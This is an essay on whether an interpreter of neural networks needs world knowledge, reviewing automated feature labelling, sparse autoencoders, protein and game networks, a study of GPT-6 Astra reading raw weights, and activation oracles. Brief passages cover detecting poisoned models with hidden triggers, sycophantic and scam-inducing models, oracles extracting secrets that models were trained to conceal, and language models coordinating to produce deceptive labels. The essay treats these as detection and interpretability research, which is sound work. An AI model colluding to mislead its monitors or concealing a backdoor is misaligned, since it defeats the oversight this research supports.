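A list of unnamed pairs is a poor explanation of how a model gets from states to capitals, and an interpreter that didn't know what a capital is could not improve it. The most serious argument against separation is that an interpreter cannot recognise a concept in the subject model if it lacks that concept itself. This applies even to simple features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Most readers of English will see that the first responds to mathematics and the second to misspellings. Someone who knew no mathematics would see three unrelated words in the first list, and someone who didn't know English spelling would see nothing odd about the second.

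Any handful of texts shares many properties, such as a similar length or a frequent letter. An interpreter has to identify the one that the feature responds to, and it can only choose among properties it can detect. If it can't detect the right one, more examples may not help, and it may choose a superficial property that happens to fit. On this view, an expert at reading language models needs roughly the same knowledge that is encoded in them.

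### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2

Much of today's automated labelling follows the method that OpenAI published in 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* sets out its three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text together with a neuron's activations on them, and writes a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
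2. From the explanation alone, GPT-4 predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token (a word or part of a word) of a text.
3. A program scores the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The score is a correlation. If *a* is the real activation on a token, *p* is the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages over all tokens, then

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

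Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 10 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0 score 0.97. A broader explanation might lead GPT-4 to predict 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which scores 0.48. The method uses world knowledge twice. GPT-4 needs knowledge of films to write the explanation above, and again to recognise a film's title when predicting activations from it.

OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons these high-scoring explanations described were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when more capable models wrote them, but people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

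OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to a concept for which people have no word. The missing-concept argument therefore applies to GPT-4 and its makers too. OpenAI also acknowledged that the explanations describe only correlations, so they may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also leave out how a neuron affects the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops may prepare a capital letter for the next word, or it may keep count of sentences. An interpreter with little world knowledge could help find out which by changing the neuron's activation and observing the output.

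OpenAI found that stronger models score higher at explaining what a network's parts stand for. This is evidence against its hope, reported by The Decoder, that smaller, trustworthy models might one day do this work.

### Labels and scores since then

Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write one-sentence descriptions of features and test the other's. For each feature, the model writing the description gets up to ten of the texts that activate it most and five from each quarter of its range of activations. The other model gets the description and a new text, and predicts whether the text activates the feature. To make the test harder, some of the new texts activate a similar feature but not this one. If a feature responds only to one particular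 bridge, the label "bridges" may do well on random texts but badly on these harder ones.

There is no set of correct labels to check a feature's label against. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature, and that language models both write the labels and judge them. Their system, which they tried on 16,384 features, has people sort the failures. These include labels that miss a shared topic or tone and labels that miss a pattern on the surface of the text, such as a common word ending. An explainer that knows a great deal can therefore overlook a pattern that a program with no knowledge of the world could find.

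The scores are also unreliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of texts, random sample, explainer and wording together changed scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, labels from autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well as those for trained networks.

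Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing, a test in which a scorer is given a text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit a feature's label. In one public collection, texts that did not activate the feature carried 3.6 marks on average, and texts that did carried 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number on the non-activating texts, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of text), against 83.8% for language models that had read the labels. A high score on such a test would therefore be poor evidence that an interpreter with little other knowledge had labelled anything well. The labels do carry information, since one scorer reached a correlation of 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones when Chen removed such cues from a related test. Chen also did not show that published rankings were wrong.

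Stronger explainers seem to write better labels. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on four measures. Clarity measures whether another model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether texts that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more than other texts do, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only with that concept. Faithfulness measures whether turning the feature up or down can push the subject model's output towards the concept.

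| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On every measure, more than half of the improvement from the weakest model to GPT-4o comes between the two smallest models, and the smallest often failed to follow the required answer format. Larger models know more about the world, but they also follow instructions and spot patterns better, and this comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of those skills. Special training can partly make up for size. Puri and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter explainer that other researchers had trained on high-scoring labels.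 It beat GPT-4o mini at the task it was trained for, although many of its labels had low purity. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that labels from another specially trained explainer helped people tell which of two similar texts activates a feature. But the 8-billion-parameter explainer started out as a general model, so it had plenty of world knowledge. A direct test would take two explainers that differ only in whether they know a subject such as biology, and compare their labels for biological features with their labels for other features.

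### One bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature, number 31164353 of about 34 million, fires most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. It also responds to the bridge's name in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Nearby features include ones for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, Governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*. In a public demonstration, Anthropic turned the feature up. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

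Now suppose the interpreter handles text as strings of symbols and knows nothing about the world. It could report that the feature fires most strongly on one sequence of tokens, and that certain sequences in other scripts and certain images also activate it strongly. It could list the sequences with weaker activations and the numbers of the neighbouring features. It could also show that turning the feature up makes the first sequence much more likely, even in answers to unrelated questions. An engineer could use this account to predict some of the model's behaviour or to suppress the feature.

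This interpreter couldn't say that all those sequences name the same object, or that the object is a bridge. It also couldn't explain what the weaker activations have in common, or why a basketball team, a politician and an earthquake are neighbours.

An interpreter that could read English but had never heard of the bridge would do much better. One of the sample texts compares something to "the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, US", which is nearly a label. The missing-concept argument is therefore weaker than it looks for features whose texts explain what they are about, though it is stronger when the texts don't state the property they share. For example, another of Templeton and colleagues' features fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel, and an interpreter may need to know already that tourists visit all three.

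Knowledge can also mislead an interpreter into choosing a familiar name that fits only a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature fitted its name, and the post notes that the typical one was irrelevant to the bridge. From the published graph, the writer estimated that the name suits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. One commenter argued that strong activations should count for more, because removing them harms the model's predictions more. Even so, an interpreter that had never heard of the bridge would not be tempted to settle for its name.

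An interpreter may be able to understand a feature without naming it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by having themselves and language models pick the odd one out of five short texts, four of which activated the same feature. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Over 56 features, Paulo and Belrose were right 65% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well or badly on mostly the same features as they did. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. They conclude that recognising a feature doesn't require putting it into words, but that an automated judge still has to be a powerful language model.

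An interpreter with access to the subject model can find the odd text more easily by running all five and seeing where the feature fires. This requires no knowledge of the texts' subject matter. A label is still useful for predicting what the feature will do on texts nobody has run, and for describing it briefly to a person.

### Proteins and chess

Explainers and researchers already know about bridges and films. Protein language models are a harder test because few people can tell what a chain of amino acids does by looking at it. These models train on such chains, usually by predicting hidden amino acids.

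Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small model called ESM-2 and compared each feature with Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have recorded what is known about many proteins. They counted a match when the feature and a database label had an F1 score above 0.5, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside a labelled region, and recall is normally the share of that region the feature covers. One feature fired on only two positions in each protein region of a certain type. Its precision was perfect, but these regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a whole region as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

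With this rule, Simon and Zou matched up to 2,548 features in a layer to Swiss-Prot, covering up to 143 biological concepts. Once biologists have written the database and someone has chosen the rule, a program can do the matching, which requires no further knowledge of biology. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched the more complex concepts, though hundreds still matched individual amino acids. Matching features to an outside database could therefore distinguish a trained model from a shuffled one, which the label scores in Heap and colleagues' experiments often could not. The number of matches also depends on the subject model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features of a much larger ESM-2 captured 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for the small one.

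But Swiss-Prot labelled fewer than 20% of the small model's features. For each of 1,200 sampled features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database's notes on about 40 proteins and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description and notes on other proteins to predict how strongly those proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The knowledge came from the database and whatever biology Claude had learned in training.

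In a few cases, the network's features revealed information missing from the Swiss-Prot database. One feature fired on a single amino acid within the Nudix box, a pattern that already had a name. It also fired strongly on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) interpreted features of the protein model ESM-2 mostly without using biological names. They described the stretch of protein around each amino acid with 44 numbers, covering how the chain bends and twists, which parts touch, and roughly what it is made of, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where each feature fires. Depending on the layer, geometry was significantly related to 84% to 94% of features, while database labels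 for particular positions covered 42% to 68%. Geometry could also distinguish between features that shared a database label. But a statistically significant relation may be too weak to predict much. The descriptions also still depend on a good deal of knowledge about proteins. The researchers had to know that bending and twisting matter, and they took the shapes from a separate database of predicted structures, since ESM-2 receives only the sequence.

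In chess, even experts may lack a concept that a network has learned. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent concepts, and used each one to pick out a few positions that illustrated it well. Grandmasters first tried to solve these positions, then saw them again with the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The four grandmasters each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, four per concept at each stage, and all of them improved.

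That study is small, but it counts against the strict form of the missing-concept argument, because the grandmasters seem to have learned something new from examples. The concept came from AlphaZero, and the researchers found it without first knowing what it was. But the grandmasters had a lifetime of chess experience, and a beginner would probably have learned little from the same positions. Perhaps an interpreter can learn a concept it lacks if it already has related ones. If it has none, examples are much less likely to be enough.

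### Leaving the names to someone else

In the work on Swiss-Prot, the biologists who supplied the names took no part in finding the features. This suggests that an interpreter could remain ignorant if it did only the structural work and passed on, for each feature, the inputs that activate it, its connections and its effects on the output. A person, a database or a second model would then add the names. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder whose features already had such names. A group of GPT-5 agents had described all 16,384 features, which came from a protein model that somebody else had trained.

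This arrangement works only if the interpreter can find the structure without first guessing what it means. Sparse autoencoders seem to show that it can, since they are trained without labels. But someone has to choose the training texts, and that choice affects which features the autoencoder finds. In the discussion under the forum post on the bridge feature, one participant described an autoencoder trained only on chess data, whose features were all about chess.

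Someone also has to judge whether the features are good. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that divide a subject arbitrarily, such as two that each respond to a random half of the terms in mathematics. Each feature looks sensible on its own, so people have to compare the texts that the two respond to in order to notice the problem. An ignorant interpreter could compare the features' effects on the output and suggest merging them if those effects are nearly the same. That would catch some arbitrary divisions, but it would miss pairs that affect the output differently and still divide the subject in a way that makes no sense to people.

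If a second model names the parts, it has the knowledge the first one lacks, and some of the danger shifts to the second model. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. A developer could at least deny the labelling model access to the weights and have several models check each other's labels, although the models may share biases.

It is less clear how such a pair would answer a question like "is this deception?" Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, deception and the pursuit of power, but they warn against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A deception feature might fire because the model is reading a spy novel. Finding out whether the feature is shaping the model's own answer requires tracing its effects, which an ignorant interpreter could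 do. But judging whether the answer is false and would mislead someone requires knowledge of the world.

A language model can use feature names to judge another model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), the judge reads a prompt, the other model's response and the labels of the features that mattered most (up to five), then decides whether the other model is toxic. It could do little with feature numbers in place of the labels.

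But people could label the examples instead of the features. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort enzymes into 161 classes using only which numbered features were active. It was right 78.9% of the time, close to the 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard program that looks for similar known proteins. The classifier did not use GPT-5's descriptions of the features, which helped explain afterwards why some features were informative. Similarly, people could give an interpreter a set of honest answers and a set of deceptive ones. Without needing a concept of deception, the interpreter could find the features that distinguish the two sets, then change those features to see whether the answers change.

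The piles may also differ in other ways. If most of the deceptive answers happen to be about money, features for money will separate the piles very well. Chen's rule for counting marks succeeded because of a similar accident. Someone who could read the labels would notice the problem quickly, while an ignorant interpreter would have to ask for new examples and see whether the features still worked. Laboratory experiments provide an independent check on the classes in an enzyme database, but there is no comparable database for deception. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. People would have to assemble the piles themselves and make them varied enough to include kinds of deception that no model has yet shown.

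## A test case: GPT-6 Astra reading raw weights

In November 2026, four MIT researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, the weights of several networks and asked what each one had learned to do (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). They were testing whether it could both find a network's structure and name it. Astra knows far more about the world than an ignorant interpreter should, so its successes can't show that an ignorant one would have succeeded. But some tasks relied on that knowledge much more than others.

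### What Astra could read

Four of the networks had learned to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Each had 17,253 weights. Astra received the weights as text, one network at a time, and had to answer in a single reply without running any code. It identified all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

Three more networks, with about 24,000 weights each, generated pictures of a circle, a triangle or a square. Astra named all three shapes, again without tools. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the last layer of such a network connects its hidden units directly to pixels, so the weights already look rather like the shape. Astra drew outlines, although the networks produce filled shapes.

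The next task used three small transformers, each trained on a different language, one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers, so nothing linked the remaining numbers to particular letters. Astra could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the models. It picked the right language out of three candidates in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only 48% to 62%. It also had to find the copying heads, the parts of the attention layers that repeat earlier text, and its answers exactly matched the measured heads in all three models. Multiplying weight matrices can reveal these heads, whatever the language. Astra was much less confident about naming the language, which requires knowing how languages differ.

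Astra then had to say which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Working from the weights with Python, it failed in all four attempts. Takehi and colleagues then let it choose up to 16 texts and see the models' attention patterns on them, which show which parts of the text each attention head draws on. It then identified the sycophantic version in all three pairs it was given. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Choosing texts that might bring out sycophancy takes some idea of how people flatter each other, so knowledge of people probably helped.

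Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space, drew the most attention. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. It could use Python and up to 50 forward passes, each running the model on a batch of texts or practice problems. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a looping text with a productive one, found the direction in which the model's activations differed between them, and edited two layers to push the activations away from looping.

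In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) kept Astra's choice of layers but replaced its texts with a simple repetition detector, and its hours of trial and error with a standard optimisation method. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. With it, the model scored 47.8% on MATH-500, against 50.9% with Astra's edit in the same test. An interpreter could therefore have made most of this repair without understanding the mathematics that the model was failing to finish.

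### From the bottom row to Breakout

The kinds of knowledge Astra used are easiest to separate in the game networks. Each network's input is a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labels by role: agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs has 32 weights leading into the first layer. These 16,000 weights make up 93% of the network, and each corresponds to a known kind of object in a known place.

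According to Maier, Takehi and colleagues explained that the weights for the agent are concentrated in the bottom row, which suggests a paddle, and that a paddle there suggests Breakout. Written out in full, this inference has six steps.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Measure the overall size of the 32 weights that leave each input | Arithmetic |
| 2. One set of 100 inputs shows where the agent is on the grid | Given by the labelled channels |
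| 3. In that set, the large weights lie along the bottom row | Arithmetic, using the given layout |
| 4. The agent was therefore only ever on the bottom row | Knowledge of how networks learn |
| 5. An agent that stays on the bottom row is a paddle | Knowledge of games |
| 6. A game with a paddle along the bottom is Breakout | Knowledge of games |

The usual measure for the first step is √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₃₂²). The fourth step works because an input that is always zero during training has no effect on the output, so training never changes its weights and they keep their small starting values. A map of the large weights therefore roughly shows where the agent has been.

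An interpreter that had never heard of video games could complete the first four steps. It would report that the network controls something confined to the bottom row, and it could make similar maps of the rewards and the moving objects. An interpreter that knows games can also name the game as Breakout and add details the maps do not show, such as that the ball bounces and that bricks disappear when it hits them. These additions are correct if the game is Breakout, but likely to be wrong if it is another game with an agent on the bottom row.

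### What the critics objected to

The post attracted criticism within a day. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) compared it to a stage magician who does the same trick by a different method each time, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the last. Astra worked from raw weights alone when it named the games and shapes and when it repaired a network that drives a simulated car. These networks had at most 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and some also ran the model. Honnibal's objection is a good one against the claim that Astra has a single deep grasp of weights. It matters less to whether skill at reading networks can be separated from other knowledge, because a narrow interpreter could use Python too.

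Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that the labelled channels make the games easy to identify. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap for each channel, and Goedecke thought most people would recognise at least three of the games from these. A reader on Hacker News disagreed, which Goedecke put down to unfamiliarity with the toy games that researchers tend to use. That reply supports the division in the table, because the arithmetic gives everyone the same heatmaps, but people need to know the games already to recognise them.

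Maier praised Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs, but thought the evidence that Astra could read weights was weak, since it consisted of four correct games and three correct shapes on problems the team had designed itself. Maier and Goedecke both pointed out that Astra relied on known human techniques. Elhage and colleagues had published the method it used to find the copying heads, and Goedecke would have repaired Qwen in much the same way. Neel Nanda, who helped explain the modular addition network, similarly called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" in a post quoted in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a narrow interpreter, because a published technique is a procedure that a developer could teach without teaching anything about chickens or paddles.

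In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried the game prompts on a 17 GB open model. The model named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with confidence of 72%, 75% and 88%, after 46 to 65 minutes on each. It was still working on Freeway when Willison published the post. Willison had lower expectations for Freeway because it is less of a classic. If the model failed on Freeway after naming the other three, that would suggest it was matching the weights to games that appeared often in its training data.

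In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute then ran the same model 33 times on each game. It named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights, so it was getting some information from the weights. It was right 15 times on Breakout, 14 on Pac-Man, 12 on Freeway and 9 on Pong. Pong is well known but came last, so fame does not explain this order. On Freeway, the model gave its most common wrong answer 11 times, nearly as often as the right one.

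A model may also name the right game by luck, because it gives the same answer for most networks. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight networks whose weights had been shuffled, with a median confidence of 80%. Astra and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed the check with shuffled weights. Each named the game correctly in 12 of 12 runs on the real weights and did no better than chance on the shuffled ones.

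### Right structure, wrong name

The Turing Institute researchers also trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, and they designed the other two. They kept the labelled channels and asked Astra about each network three times.

Astra reliably found the layout. In Whac-A-Mole, it located all nine holes and named the game every time. In an earlier version of that network, which had trained for less time and used only six holes, Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described this almost perfectly as moving down past moving hazards to reach a moving target on the bottom row, but then called the game Frogger in all three runs. The description was a better answer than the name, and an interpreter that didn't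 know Frogger would have given only the description.

Astra mostly failed to work out the games' rules. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing, but Astra inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In the spaceship game, it never worked out that the spaceship fired the bullets. It did better in one run on a game where the player stays on the middle row and shoots up and down. Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights although the player never changed rows. It concluded, with 64% confidence, that they fired at targets. It reached this conclusion mainly by finding a contradiction in the weights, though knowing that games often involve shooting also helped.

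Astra had similar trouble with poisoned language models. The Turing Institute researchers trained two small models and taught one of them to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Reading the weights as text, Astra picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs. It noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained weights in that model and untouched starting values in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, and it didn't find the keyword in any run. Astra also compared pairs of add-ons that changed a model's personality, one harmless and one that made the model lie or run a scam. It chose the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases but never worked out what that add-on did. Knowing more about lies and scams would hardly have helped, since Astra must already know plenty about both. It didn't recover enough of the structure to use that knowledge.

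Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested naming more directly, using Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude had no tools, and the prompts left out the names of the datasets and classes. Given a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset and correctly found that the last layer's weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, those four outputs are vehicles and the rest are animals.

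Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network computed. Claude found the group at its new position but named its members using the standard order, so it described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In a separate session on the original network, Claude explained the limit: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

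Claude went further wrong on a network trained on satellite images, which was 99.57% accurate. It correctly found that a feature responding to green favoured output 4, which was trees. But it had decided that the network classified animals, so it called the output "frog". Ahmed tested only one model and ran most conditions once, but *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), another replication with Claude, also found that Claude falls back on prior expectations when asked what data a network learned from.

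These mistakes are relevant to the missing-concept argument because they show that having a concept is not enough to identify it from weights alone. Claude has the concept of a tree and still failed to recognise trees in the weights. Its knowledge of famous datasets led it to a confident wrong answer. An interpreter without that knowledge could have reported the green feature and left output 4 unnamed.

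Ahmed's experiments also show that some of the "arithmetic" depends on facts about software. Claude worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. PyTorch, which Ahmed used, keeps a running estimate of how much each signal varies. The estimate starts at 1, and each step keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. After three steps the starting value still contributes 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and many of the estimates were close to that. This rule technically counts as world knowledge, but any interpreter would need to know such rules, and they wouldn't help it manipulate anyone.

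Models do well when they only have to identify the mechanism, at least in very small networks. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested a midsize open model on networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated game against an opponent. The model had to recover the rules each network used to choose its next move, and Crayton checked its answers against every possible sequence of up to ten opponent moves. The model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies, but it could repair a damaged network in only 4 of 18 cases.

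*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on networks with 3,457. The game networks are five times larger than the latter, and Astra could probably name them only because a picture of the first layer is enough to suggest a game.

Tools help with larger networks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) let five models analyse weights numerically. They scored between 0.47 and 0.93 out of 1 on ten reading tasks, but only between 0.19 and 0.57 on repairing networks. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher at reading than the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.67 against 0.66). This is only weak evidence that reading skill does not simply grow with general ability, because each model tried each task only twice and runs suspected of breaking the rules counted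 as zero.

### The missing control

Every reader in these experiments was a general model that already knew about games and standard datasets. To find out whether that knowledge helps with anything besides naming, one would need to compare readers that have it with readers that don't. The experiment could go like this:

1. Invent several games that resemble no published game, and train networks to play them. Train other networks on famous games for comparison.
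2. Number the input channels instead of naming them. In half of the trials, also put the grid cells in a random order.
3. Give the weights to two readers that are equally good at mathematics and interpretability, only one of which knows about games.
4. Ask both readers to predict the network's move on a set of new boards. Ask for the name of the game separately.

If the readers predict moves equally well and differ only in naming the famous games, then knowledge of games only helps with labeling. If the knowledgeable reader predicts better on the famous games alone, that would suggest it fills gaps in its reading by remembering how those games work. If it also predicts better on the invented games, then general ideas about games, such as that players avoid enemies, would be helping it find structure. This last result would count most against separating skill at reading networks from other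 knowledge.

Several follow-ups ran parts of this experiment, but none ran all of it. The Turing Institute researchers invented games but kept the labels. Ahmed withheld the class names but used a reader that had memorized the most famous dataset. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used unpublished games, but it gave the models the rules and had them write weights.

Removing the labels might matter less than one would expect. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could translate it into code even when the Turing Institute researchers told them nothing about the game. Both worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Claude also identified the ball and the paddle. But only about 4% of that network's weights are nonzero, and trained weights are much messier.

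Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave Astra a picture's colour values as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's width or height. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. A model that can do this could presumably recover the layout of a grid as well, so the trials with cells in random order would be essential.

The hardest part would be getting a reader that lacks knowledge of games. Developers would have to train two models on data that differed only in whether it covered games, or take two identical models and remove the knowledge from one. Telling Astra to ignore what it knows about games would not be enough, because nobody could check whether it had. Even a model that had never read about video games would know about balls, walls and crossing roads. The experimenters would have to decide how much of this counts as knowledge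 of games, and test both readers for it before showing them any weights.

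## Interpreters built from the model they interpret

Astra worked from weights written out as text. A language model can also take in another network's activations directly, because it converts every word of its input into a list of numbers. Researchers put an activation where the numbers for a word would normally go, then ask in English what it contains. This is easier if the interpreter represents things much as the subject model does, so most researchers build the interpreter from a copy of the subject. Such an interpreter fails the test of separation because it starts with all of the subject's world knowledge.

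### Asking questions about an activation

The earliest methods needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt and let an ordinary model continue the text. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with activations from scientific documents. When the prompt was a request for the document's topic, the model generated a reply that the document was empty. Results were better when the prompt began "The following is a scientific abstract", but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

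LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, added training. Its data are artificial conversations in which an instruction tells an AI assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The researchers had the instruction, so they knew the right answers to questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" and could train a model to answer them from activations alone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle works as follows:

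1. Run the subject model on a text and save its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each saved activation.
3. While the oracle processes the question, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.
5. During training, compare its answer with the known one and adjust the oracle.

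The third step needs some care, because activations from different layers differ greatly in size. If *h* is the oracle's own activation and *v* is the saved one, the oracle continues with

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. With *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (0, 20), the saved activation shrinks to (0, 5), the same length as *h*, and the result is (3, 9). Only the direction of *v* matters. In the fifth step, training changes only a small add-on to the network. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle and a fine-tuned subject can therefore share all their weights except for two such add-ons.

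Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three types: the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no questions about texts (such as whether a review is positive), and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved activations. The prediction exercises need no labels, so any text can supply them. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end GPU.

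They then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty of these models played a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow coded instructions without revealing them, the oracles scored 59% against 52%. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, not from these fine-tuned versions.

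### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

An oracle can give a right answer without learning much about what the subject computed. It might use the activation to reconstruct part of the original text, then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this problem, known as text inversion, among the reasons that oracles are hard to evaluate. It matters for separation because answering from the reconstructed text requires world knowledge. If the oracle recovers the name "Marie Curie" and someone asks for the person's profession, it can say "physicist" from memory, even if the subject wasn't representing her profession.

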